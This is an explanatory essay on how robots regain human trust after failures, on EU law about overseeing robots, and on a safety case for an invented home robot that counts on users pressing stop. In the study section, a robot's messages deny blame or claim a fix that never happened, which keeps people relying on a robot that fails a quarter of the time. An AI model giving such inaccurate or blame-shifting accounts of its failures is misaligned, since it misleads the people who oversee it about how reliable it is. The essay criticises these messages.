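After a failure, a robot can display or speak a message meant to regain people's trust. In one simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, apologies and promises worked if the robot gave them when it next asked people to follow it, but not if it gave them straight after the mistake.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared four kinds of message in a simulated hospital. They recruited 19 people online and analysed data from 16, excluding three who did not seem to take the task seriously. In each of 60 trials, a participant either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it on screen, and also had to count coloured shapes to simulate sorting medicine.

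A robot working by itself succeeded 75% of the time. A success earned 50 points and a failure cost 100, while steering the robot by hand earned 30. After each failure, the participant saw one of these messages:

- a short explanation, such as a mix-up over room numbers
- a long explanation, such as a smudge on the camera that staff had since cleaned
- an apology with a promise that it would not happen again
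- a denial that blamed, for instance, the room information the robot had received

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each person's trust is either high or low. The model infers the level from the person's choices and estimates how often each event changes it:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
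| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Participant steers the robot | 14% | 0% |

Denial was best at preserving high trust, and the long explanation was best at restoring lost trust. People sent the robot off alone in 100% of simple deliveries and 91% of complicated ones when their estimated trust was high, but only about half the time when it was low.

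The evidence for ranking the messages is weak. Sixteen people made 960 choices, so even if they had always sent the robot alone, it would have failed only about 240 times, or 60 times per message. The 10% and 4% in the last column are therefore based on only a few cases. Every failure also came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any message worked better than none.

There is a more basic problem with calling this repair. By the study's own scoring, sending the robot alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half of the 30 points for steering it. The success rate at which relying on the robot starts to pay is

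break-even = (30 + 100) ÷ (50 + 100) ≈ 87%

A robot that succeeds 75% of the time falls well short of that. The participants with low trust were closer to the right answer, and a message that restored their trust lowered their scores. The long explanations were especially misleading because they said that someone had fixed or was fixing the fault, while the success rate stayed at 75%. Mangalindan and colleagues warn against denials that shift blame away from a robot that was at fault. The same objection applies to an explanation that reports an improvement that hasn't happened.

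Some participants may have knowingly given up points to avoid the effort of steering the robot, since they received a flat $12. If so, they too relied on a robot without overestimating it.

These failures were all incomplete deliveries. If each failure deducted 10,000 points instead of 100, the break-even success rate would be 99.8%. A household could therefore sensibly rely on a robot to fetch towels but not to carry boiling water, even if it was equally reliable at both.

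### Better ratings without better oversight

The experiments differ in what they changed:

| What happened | Behavior | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Robot failed in a virtual maze (Wagner and colleagues) | Use fell by 50% | Trust fell by about as much |
| Robot failed in a real building (Wagner and colleagues) | Nearly everyone still followed | Most had noticed the mistake |
| Home robot was faulty (Salem and colleagues) | People still did odd things for it | Opinion of the robot changed |
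| Crowd ran the other way (Wagner) | Following fell from 75% to 45% | – |
| Robot explained its failures (Mangalindan and colleagues) | Choices shifted, but no comparison with silence | Trust ratings matched the choices |
| Robot offered encouragement (Heron and Lau) | No reliable difference in task accuracy | Trust rose |

The last row comes from *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), a small pilot study in which people solved puzzles with a talking robot. One version of the robot offered help and encouragement when a person seemed frustrated, and the other gave only direct answers. People trusted the encouraging version more but did not solve the puzzles reliably better with it. They may also have relied on it more, since task accuracy doesn't measure reliance. If so, friendliness would have increased reliance without any evidence that the robot deserved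 it. The lower anxiety scores in the waiter study have a similar weakness.

A maker that tests its robot only with questionnaires could improve its results every year by making the robot more likable. Wagner has found that people's recorded movements often conflict with what they say they do, so tests also need to record people's behavior. The relevant measures for oversight are how often people intervene when the robot is wrong and how often they intervene when it is right.

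### Showing people where the robot fails

A robot could help by showing when it is unsure. Suppose the robot that fails at 1 task in 100 marks 5% of its tasks as uncertain, and those tasks contain 80% of its failures. A user who watches only the marked tasks, and is as attentive as before, would flag 64 failures and 21 successes in 10,000 tasks. That would make 75% of the flags correct instead of 14%. But the user would miss 36 failures instead of 20, because nobody would be watching the tasks where the robot is wrongly confident.

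These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments in the table tested such a display. The medicine study suggests that without one, people judge how reliable a robot is by how hard the job looks. Participants relied on the robot less for complicated deliveries, although it was just as likely to succeed at those. A confidence display has to be more accurate than these judgments, and Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, recommend checking confidence estimates against how often the robot is right.

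New users could also learn a robot's limits in a supervised first session, but an ordinary demonstration of a reliable robot will probably show no failures. If the robot fails at 1% of tasks, a session of ten tasks has a 90% chance of showing none, and a user would have to watch 299 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The supervisor therefore has to cause some failures on purpose, for example by dimming the lights or putting two similar bottles side by side.

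Seeing a robot fail does not always stop people from following it later. The Georgia Tech participants had watched the robot get lost on an ordinary walk and may not have thought this was relevant to a fire. In the medicine study, people practised the same task they would later have to make decisions about. In the model, the chance that a participant began the main experiment with low trust was 94%. Mangalindan and colleagues attribute this partly to failures during the five practice trials. They didn't test this explanation, but it suggests staging failures in the situations where the user will later have to step in.

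A session full of staged failures could also leave people thinking that the robot fails constantly. The supervisor should tell them the real failure rate and show them plenty of successes. People also need to practise stopping the robot and see whether it stays standing. Nobody can stage a real collision, but a slow approach towards a foam dummy would let people practise stopping an arm before it touches anything.

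Pagliarani and colleagues propose capability onboarding, which means introducing people to what a robot can and can't do before they depend on it. The proposal is part of a broader framework for robots that work around people. They argue that a maker should have to show that the robot is safe, that its behavior is easy to anticipate, and that people's expectations match what it has demonstrated. The last requirement would count against a robot whose friendly looks lead people to expect more than it can do. They present the framework as a research agenda, and its requirements still need validation across different users and tasks.

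A useful trial would give half of a group of buyers such a session and the other half the usual manual, then compare the two halves' interventions several months later. By then, software updates would have changed where some of the robots fail, and some of the people using them would never have attended the session.

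## European rules on what a user can be expected to do

European law limits how much a robot's maker can leave to the buyer, though it does not require makers to give buyers a training session. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for a robot's design, the AI Act adds rules for some of the AI inside it, and the Product Liability Directive determines who pays if the robot injures someone.

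### Mistakes a maker has to plan for

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires makers to account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that goes against the instructions but "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". Makers must design the machine to prevent such use if it would create a risk, and to keep foreseeable human errors from leading to hazardous situations.

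Suppose a company sold a dancing humanoid like the one in Cupertino to European restaurants. It is easy to predict that guests will ask for it to come closer and that staff will sometimes press the wrong button. The regulation ranks warnings last among protective measures, so a manual telling users to keep a metre clear would not be enough if the maker could have designed the robot to check the space before dancing.

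Makers also have to consider how much attention a machine requires. The regulation tells them to reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account ergonomic principles such as "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This doesn't ban such monitoring, but the principle would be hard to reconcile with a home robot that is safe only if its owner watches it all afternoon.

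The regulation defines an operator as anyone, trained or not, who operates, cleans or moves the machine, among other tasks. Manufacturers must design the controls to suit the operators they can expect. Where relevant, a partly autonomous robot must also communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way operators can understand.

### Stop controls

Most machines must have an emergency stop that is clearly visible, quick to reach and available in every operating mode. It must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. People must be able to use any control "without hesitation or loss of time and without ambiguity".

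AgiBot's X2 would have trouble meeting these requirements. Its three-button emergency stop is hardly unambiguous, and the extra tap in the app adds a delay, although the regulation requires confirmation for some controls that perform several actions. A robot that collapses onto someone next to it also creates an additional risk.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine has to cut the power to its motors after a normal stop, which would make a standing humanoid fall. The regulation also allows an "operational stop" that leaves the power on, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. The balanced halt in the Siemens cell resembles this, but the regulation allows an operational stop for operational reasons and does not mention balance. Where current technology can't meet a requirement, the maker has to get as close as possible, and makers of humanoids will probably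 rely on that clause.

A maker can leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not stop the machine any sooner. 1X lists no emergency stop button for NEO. If 1X sold the robot under this regulation, it would have to provide an emergency stop or show that the exception applies.

The regulation is clearer about lost connections. A failed wireless link must not create a hazard, and a remote-controlled mobile machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive. If a lost connection was really what made the robot in Beijing thrash on the floor, the robot would not have met this requirement in Europe.

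### Robots that learn

Extra rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The regulation doesn't define the term, which seems aimed at machines whose behavior changes as they learn. The maker must assess the risks of the changes it intends over the machine's lifetime. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and must be correctable at all times. Neither the machine nor its user may change its settings during learning if the change could create a hazard.

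An owner could therefore teach such a robot where the cups go, but could not teach it to ignore its speed limit near people. The rule about a defined task is harder to apply to a humanoid advertised for almost any chore, because defining the task as "housework" excludes very little.

Software that makes safety decisions must also record data about them, and the maker must ensure the data stays available for a year so that national authorities can check whether the machine complies. Such data could also answer questions that the Cupertino video left open, such as whether the robot received a stop command.

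### Watching a robot from elsewhere

The Machinery Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can perform its essential safety functions without constant operator interaction. Such machinery must work in an enclosed area or detect people, pets and obstacles that matter for safety. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on someone's constant attention to keep people near the machine safe.

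Where relevant, such a machine also needs a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alerts them to dangers that require intervention. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not run if the function is inactive. The definition of a supervisor doesn't require training, so an owner with a phone app could be one.

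The supervisor can only start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position. The function may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting the machine, but read literally, it would also block a remote stop when the camera fails. The Commission should clarify the rule, because a supervisor who can no longer see the machine has a good reason to stop it.

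A 1X Expert who folds laundry through a headset does much more than this and would fit the regulation's definition of a driver, which includes someone who guides a machine by remote control. 1X would then need the robot to stop automatically if the connection is lost, a feature it has not publicly described.

### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires their providers, usually the makers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

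- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override what it does
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

This covers most of the response chain. Article 14 covers what the robot does as well as what the person does, so a button that makes a humanoid fall on someone would not satisfy it. But it sets no time limit, and a person who understands the robot perfectly may still need more than the two seconds in the earlier example.

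The provider has to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't ensure that they resist it. In the main Georgia Tech experiment, all 13 people who had just seen the robot perform badly still followed it.

Article 14 also distinguishes measures built into the system from those the provider leaves to the "deployer", the person or organisation using the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. For example, a restaurant waiter who was given the stop control but punished for every interruption would have little authority.

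### When a robot counts as high-risk

The law firm Osborne Clarke's guide *Artificial intelligence* gives two conditions for classifying AI in a product as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and the relevant product law must require an assessment by an outside body.

Whether machinery needs outside assessment depends on a short list in the Machinery Regulation, which includes self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A robot that uses a learned network to detect people and stop the arm would therefore probably be high-risk. A robot that uses an ordinary laser scanner for this, and a language model only to choose the right drink, would probably not be.

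It is less clear whether the high-risk rules apply to the network that moves the arm. The AI Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people, which could cover this network. But if a separate scanner performs the safety functions, the network isn't on the machinery list. It could then fall outside the high-risk rules, even though they would still cover the AI that stops the arm.

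It is also unclear whether a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale counts as self-evolving. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with classification, but they date from May, before the EU amended the law in July.

### What changed in July 2026

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Separate rules for a list of sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

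The amendments also exempted high-risk AI in machinery from most of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements must reflect Article 14, the AI Act's other design requirements, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but they don't have to reflect Article 26.

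Makers of high-risk robots will therefore have to make oversight possible, but the AI Act will not require a restaurant that uses one to assign oversight to someone competent and trained. The stated reason for changing how the Act treats machinery was to avoid overlapping rules. That is reasonable for design requirements, but the Machinery Regulation mainly covers makers and sellers, so it had no equivalent duty for businesses that use machines. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* from KAN, a German body that works on workplace safety standards, the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

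### One robot in a restaurant and a home

Suppose a company sells a wheeled robot that fetches drinks with its arm. A learned network detects people and stops the arm when someone gets too close, and an outside body has to assess that network. The company's customers include a restaurant and a family.

| | Restaurant | Private home |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies | Applies unless the robot is a household appliance |
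| Design for human oversight | New machinery rules by August 2028 | Same, if the Machinery Regulation applies |
| AI Act duty to assign trained overseers | No, because machinery is exempt | No, because the family is not a deployer either |
| Training under workplace law | Employer has to train staff | None for family members |

The restaurant uses the robot under its own authority, so it fits the definition of a deployer, but Article 26 no longer applies to this kind of product. EU workplace law requires employers to inform and train workers about the equipment they use. That should cover a waiter who works near the robot, but it doesn't provide nearby diners with training or a stop control.

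The waiter is also a "professional user" under the Machinery Regulation because the waiter uses the robot at work. Makers must provide essential safety information on paper if non-professionals can be expected to use a machine, but use by a waiter doesn't create that duty, even if the waiter has no robotics training.

The AI Act's rule on AI literacy has similar gaps. Businesses used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July they have only had to take measures to support staff in learning about it, without guaranteeing any level of knowledge. Read literally, the exemption for high-risk machinery AI also applies to this rule. The AI Act would then require a restaurant to support its staff's learning if it used a less risky robot, but not if it used a high-risk one.

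If the restaurant's robot read customers' faces to tell whether it had made a mistake, it might count as an emotion recognition system. This is one of the listed sensitive uses, to which the AI Act applies directly, so Articles 14 and 26 could apply again and the restaurant could have a legal duty to assign trained overseers. The same feature could help with oversight, since watching people's reactions helped a robot identify errors sooner in the bench-building experiment described earlier.

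The family had no duty to appoint a trained overseer even before the amendments. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that Article 3 excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer, and that Article 2 separately exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations.

The duty to assign trained overseers applies to professional use, wherever it takes place. Medical devices are still directly under the AI Act. If a feeding robot counted as a medical device that needed outside assessment, a care company using it in a client's home would have to assign trained overseers from August 2028, but someone like Jonathan Ko, using his own robot to eat dinner, would not.

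A maker that sells a robot to a family must still design for foreseeable misuse, provide safety information on paper and, if the AI is high-risk, make oversight possible. Nobody at home has a legal duty to carry out measures that the maker leaves to the deployer, so the maker should build the important ones into the robot.

The Machinery Regulation might not cover a home robot, however, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum cleaner is probably excluded, but it is unclear whether a humanoid that does laundry counts as a household appliance. If it does, the detailed rules on stop controls and supervision don't apply to it. Its AI would probably not be high-risk either, because the radio equipment law lets makers assess ordinary safety themselves.

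General product safety law would still require the robot to be safe. But households would then have less specific protection than restaurants, even though they are more likely to have a toddler and less likely to have anyone who has practised stopping the robot. The Commission could prevent this by stating that general-purpose home robots are machinery.

### Who pays when someone gets hurt

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires makers to compensate people for harm from a defective product, even if the makers were not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

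Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to foreseeable "use and misuse". The final article mentions only use, but the directive's introduction explains that foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Its examples are a machine user who loses concentration and the predictable behavior of children.

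Warnings count as part of how the maker presents the product, but they can't by themselves make a defective product safe. A maker therefore couldn't escape liability just by warning owners to watch the robot constantly, if people were entitled to expect a robot that didn't need constant watching.

An injured person's own fault can reduce their compensation or rule it out. Suppose a defective robot burns its owner, who had ignored an alarm, and a court puts the damage at €50,000. If the court finds the owner 20% responsible, it could reduce the award to €40,000. National courts will have to decide whether failing to press a stop button within two seconds counts as fault, and for an untrained person it usually shouldn't.

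If a defect causes the robot to burn a diner and a waiter also fails to stop it, the waiter's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the diner. The maker may be able to recover some of the money from the restaurant under national law. An owner who is injured partly through their own mistake, however, may receive less compensation.

The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, this is easier if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. That wouldn't necessarily help someone hurt by a robot that was correctly performing a dance in the wrong place. They might have to show that the design was unsafe, for instance because the robot didn't check how much space it had. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can accept that one is likely.

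The directive covers injury, damage to private property and some loss of data. It does not cover a wrong drink. It also excludes property used only for business, such as a restaurant's tableware. A customer who wants a refund for a robot that can't fold towels has to rely on contract and consumer law.

### Standards for service and balancing robots

These laws set goals, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. Following a standard is voluntary, but if the EU has formally recognised it, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

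ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for service robots. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including ones that fetch things, help people move, or carry people. Makers have to identify hazards, remove them or protect people from them, and tell users about the risks that remain. The hazards include wrong decisions by the robot and people failing to notice the robot. The revised edition, which was at the final draft stage in June 2026, extends the standard to service robots more generally.

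ISO 25785-1 is a planned standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, such as humanoids. It appears to be still in development, and in August 2026 Ding and colleagues found no standard that covered what a walking robot itself must do to stop safely. Because ISO 25785-1 is for industrial robots, completing it would not settle what a humanoid must do when a non-expert user presses stop at home.

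### The American comparison

In the United States, no general federal law requires an outside body to approve a robot before it goes on sale. Makers and sellers must report serious hazards in consumer products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall. In workplaces, OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously harm them. Product liability is mostly state law. Courts commonly consider whether the maker could have foreseen a misuse, and most states reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. In California, a diner hurt by a dancing robot could sue the maker over its design and the restaurant over how it used the robot. US law therefore relies more on employers to prevent harm and on lawsuits after it happens, while the EU places more detailed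 duties on makers before a sale.

### Should users have duties at all?

Users know and control many things that a maker can't. A restaurant decides how close the tables are, and a parent knows that a toddler is asleep behind the sofa. If users didn't have to keep the floor clear or install safety updates, makers would have to design for every possible room, and some useful robots would never reach the market. An employer can also train people and pay someone to hold the stop control, so dropping Article 26 for machinery is hard to justify.

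On the other hand, a duty to intervene doesn't make anyone faster or more attentive. It could also give makers less reason to improve the robot, if they could blame the owner for stopping it too late. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". The person with the duty may also be the one in danger, and it would be unfair to blame someone who can barely move for failing to stop a robot that was feeding them.

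The best compromise is to give users duties they can carry out in advance, without time pressure. An owner can keep the robot out of a child's bedroom, and a restaurant can clear a metre of space around it and make sure someone on every shift has practised stopping it. Neither should be legally responsible for stopping a robot arm within two seconds.

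## A safety case that counts on the user pressing stop

A robot maker can rely on its customers for safety without giving them any legal duty, by assuming that someone will press stop when the robot becomes dangerous. A safety case makes such assumptions explicit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The maker has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, which a checklist of good practices doesn't require.

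No home robot maker appears to have published a full safety case, and the nearest published work is more general. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports on a workshop that asked regulators and assurance bodies what evidence they would expect in a safety case for an autonomous robot, and whether that case should differ from one for a machine that a person operates. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) surveys reusable patterns for safety arguments, using the example of a warehouse robot that might hit obstacles or fall down the stairs. The home robot in the following case is therefore invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

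### The first version of the case

Porter is a 40 kg wheeled robot with one arm. It fetches drinks and clears tables in private homes. Its owner can stop it with a red button on its body or in a phone app. Porter stays upright without power, so pressing stop doesn't make it fall.

The maker has sold 10,000 of these robots. It expects each one to make an arm movement that would injure someone, if nothing prevented it, once in 50 years. That is 200 dangerous movements a year across all the robots. The company considers 20 injuries a year acceptable, although a real target would depend on how serious they were. Meeting that target requires preventing nine out of ten of the injuries.

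The top claim is that Porter is acceptably safe for untrained people to use at home, because its arm injures no more than 20 people a year. Four sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The maker knows the ways Porter's arm can hurt someone | A hazard analysis that includes children, visitors and foreseeable misuse |
| 2. The arm makes at most 200 dangerous movements a year | Long tests in realistic homes, then logs from customers' robots |
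| 3. The user stops the robot in time in 90% of these cases | Tests of ordinary owners and visitors in their own homes |
| 4. The other claims hold in every home where Porter works, and after each software update | Repeat tests, and limits on where and how people may use it |

The table covers only the argument. A safety case also includes the documents the argument refers to, as *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains for automated vehicles.

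The second claim is demanding, but the maker can test it. If Porter works two hours a day, one dangerous movement in 50 years is one in 36,500 hours. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than that, the maker would need about 110,000 hours of testing without a dangerous movement. A hundred robots running day and night could do this in six and a half weeks.

The third claim has no such evidence, because it rests on a sentence in the manual that tells owners to watch the robot. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is more candid in its worked case for an AI coding agent. The case lists what each step depends on and what could undo it, which the paper calls defeaters. Its conclusion is only that the company could argue the agent is safe to deploy once it had built the controls and collected the evidence. Porter's third claim has obvious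 defeaters: the owner is asleep, the phone is charging upstairs, or the only person in the room is a young child.

The premise that the user will stop the robot in time contains four smaller ones, which follow the response chain:

- Someone who is able to stop Porter is watching it.
- That person notices the dangerous movement and judges that it calls for a stop.
- They reach the control and use it in time.
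- Porter then stops before it hurts anyone.

INERIS, a French institute that studies industrial risks, divides safety measures that rely on a person into similar steps, starting with getting the information and choosing what to do. It also assesses whether the person can respond quickly enough.

### Why machine safety standards put the user last

ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machines, requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), a national edition with identical technical content, sets out three steps:

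1. Remove the hazard through the design, or reduce it, for example by limiting the machine's force, weight or speed.
2. Protect people from the remaining hazards with safeguards, such as a barrier or a sensor that stops the machine.
3. Tell users about any risk that is left, through warnings, instructions and advice on training.

Only the first step can eliminate a hazard. The standard puts it first because built-in features are likely to keep working, whereas safeguards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Designers must not use training or experience as a substitute for the first two steps where those are practicable. They must also allow for the "relatively low reliability" of attention and correct behaviour compared with proven technical measures. Porter's maker has done the opposite by relying on an instruction to prevent 180 injuries a year.

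The order is unlikely to change soon, because a draft of the next edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps it. The draft also adds unintended changes in an AI system's behaviour to the malfunctions that designers must consider.

An emergency stop belongs to the second step, but only as a complementary measure. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) forbids designers to use one in place of safeguards. A safeguard such as a light curtain reacts to a person's presence, but an emergency stop does nothing until someone has recognised an emergency, when harm may be only a fraction of a second away. The button is still worth having because designers can't foresee every emergency.

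ISO 13850 also requires that a single action trigger the stop and that people not have to consider the consequences before pressing the button. Porter's wheels make this easier to achieve than legs would.

### How many injuries the user would prevent

Suppose someone able to stop Porter is watching it during 30% of its dangerous movements. Suppose they notice 53% of the movements they are watching, reach the control in time in 70% of those cases, and the stop then works 95% of the time. The share of injuries they prevent is

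0.30 × 0.53 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.11

The user prevents about 11% of the injuries, so 179 still occur each year instead of 20. For a tenfold reduction, the user would have to prevent 90% of them, which requires succeeding about 97% of the time at each of the four steps (0.974^4 ≈ 0.90).

Perfecting any single step would not be enough:

| Step raised to 100% | Injuries prevented | Injuries left per year |
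|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 179 |
| Watching | 35% | 130 |
| Noticing | 20% | 160 |
| Reaching the control in time | 15% | 170 |
| Robot stops | 11% | 178 |

The last row should worry a maker that spends most of its safety budget on a better stop button. A more reliable button would prevent about one injury a year here, because people rarely get as far as pressing it.

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task, offers a rough check on these numbers. One widely used method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. It starts with a standard failure probability for a type of task, then multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

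factor = (maximum effect − 1) × share + 1

The share, from 0 to 1, is the analyst's judgement of how strongly the condition applies. HEART's starting value for a fairly simple task that someone does quickly or with little attention is 0.09. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation can multiply this by up to 17, and a shortage of time by up to 11. If the analyst chooses a share of 0.2 for unfamiliarity and 0.1 for time, the result is

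0.09 × (16 × 0.2 + 1) × (10 × 0.1 + 1) = 0.09 × 4.2 × 2 ≈ 0.76

An owner who is watching Porter would therefore fail to stop it 76% of the time. The earlier figures imply 63% for the same steps (1 − 0.53 × 0.70), but this is weak support for the 76%, which depends heavily on the two shares. Halving both would give 35%, and doubling both would give an impossible 200%. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that such methods require expertise and are easy to misapply. Even at a 35% failure rate, the user would prevent only about 18% of injuries, because nobody is watching most of the time.

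### The credit that chemical plants give an operator

Companies that run chemical plants have long had the same problem, because they often count on an operator to respond to an alarm before a tank overflows or a vessel bursts. HSE's *Control systems* assumes that in a well-designed system, the operator will typically fail to take the right action 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular monitoring, a plant may achieve 1 in 100 at best. In its guidance on operator response, HSE treats an alarm and its operator as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims a larger reduction has to treat them as a safety instrumented system, which must meet a more demanding standard.

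*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave operators no credit for responding to alarms, while others allowed a factor of 100. A former HSE inspector writes in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* that protection from major hazards must not depend on a person's response to an alarm.

Porter's maker has therefore given an untrained household the credit that HSE would typically give a trained operator. That operator is on duty, has an alarm to signal the danger, and often has minutes to respond. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that estimates how long the operator needs to decide and act before crediting them with a tenfold risk reduction. An owner with two seconds to stop a robot arm would have trouble qualifying for that credit.

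Even the operator's 90% needs support. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to achieve it. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom helped create layer of protection analysis, discuss the method in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. Plants use it to work out how much each safety measure reduces a risk. The three insist that a company has to test and document a human response before counting it, and report that most companies have no programme for this. They also warn against taking failure rates from a handbook, because local conditions often matter more than anything else.

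They also warn against assessing a safety measure without the parts it depends on. Several companies found that their pressure relief valves failed in 0.1–2% of cases. But the valves connecting them to the equipment were wrongly closed 1–4% of the time, even though they were tagged to be left open. A relief valve behind a closed valve is useless, so its failure rate has to include that mistake.

For the same reason, the 95% for Porter's stop has to account for times when the phone's battery is flat or the robot has parked with its red button against a wall. A laboratory test of the button would miss both. In the trial of the feeding robot, one of the three emergency stop presses did not register.

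### When the steps affect each other

Multiplying the four percentages is correct only if the maker measures each one in cases where the earlier steps succeeded. Porter's figures don't meet this condition. The 70% for reaching the control might come from a test in which a researcher told people when to press. At home, someone who notices late has less time to reach it. Suppose half of those who notice are early and reach the control 90% of the time, while the other half are late and reach it 20% of the time. The average falls to 55%, and the user prevents 8% of injuries instead of 11%.

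Dependence can also make the result look better. Suppose half of the dangerous movements happen on quiet evenings, when the owner watches 50% of the time and notices 76% of what they watch. The other half happen on busy mornings, when the owner watches 10% of the time and notices 30%. The averages are still 30% and 53%, but the user now prevents 14% of injuries overall, with 25% prevented in the evening and only 2% in the morning. If the children are running around the kitchen in the morning and asleep in the evening, the user is least likely to prevent an injury when the children are most at risk.

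The 53% comes from the Kyushu restaurant experiment, where users rescued 8 of 15 failed orders. Those failures involved wrong drinks, so the rate is weak evidence about failures involving a moving arm. It also counts only the failures people reported, and they may have noticed more, so it may already include part of the third step.

The conclusion doesn't depend on this number. Across the plausible range for the restaurant, 30–75%, the user would prevent 6–15% of injuries. Even a user who noticed everything while watching would prevent only 20%.

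### Practice, training and remote staff

Users can get better at stopping a robot with practice. Henry Evans learned within four days to switch his head-controlled robot to idle by instinct, but he used that control constantly. Porter makes a dangerous movement only once in 50 years, so most owners would never experience one. Drills could partly make up for this. *LOPA and Human Factors* recommends that plants train people by demonstration and check their responses again at least once a year. If drills raised the chances of noticing the danger and of reaching the control to 95% each, the user would prevent 26% of injuries. Users could never prevent more than 30% unless they also watched the robot more, because drills don't help when they are looking away.

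A maker could force people to pay attention by letting the arm move only while someone holds down a button. Letting go would stop it, much as the man with muscle sensors stopped his robot by relaxing. This makes sense for a robot that feeds someone, but few people would buy a robot to clear the table if they had to stand beside it holding a button.

Instructions and training help, and HSE's better figure of 1 in 100 depends on them. But Porter's maker can train only the people it can reach, who probably won't include a babysitter or a visiting grandfather. ISO 12100 requires designers to consider people who know very little about the machine, including children. Better instructions could improve a safety case that already has strong safeguards, but they can't replace the safeguards.

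Remote staff could back up the user. They would count as a separate layer more easily than a second relative would. Under layer of protection analysis, a company can count each work group only once per scenario, and two people in the same room may be distracted by the same thing. But staff can help only while they are connected. If they watched Porter for 10% of its working time and stopped 60% of the dangerous movements they saw, they would prevent 6% of the injuries that the owner missed, raising the total prevented from 11% to 16%. To reach 90%, they would have to prevent 89% of the injuries the owner missed, so they would need to watch almost constantly and stop almost every dangerous movement they saw, despite the delay on the video link.

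The maker could still argue that any human check is better than none. This is true of the button itself, which prevents about 21 injuries a year in this example. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) complains that many organisations are prejudiced against counting human responses, or don't trust their own teams to judge when to do so. The complaint is fair for a plant with good alarms and regular drills.

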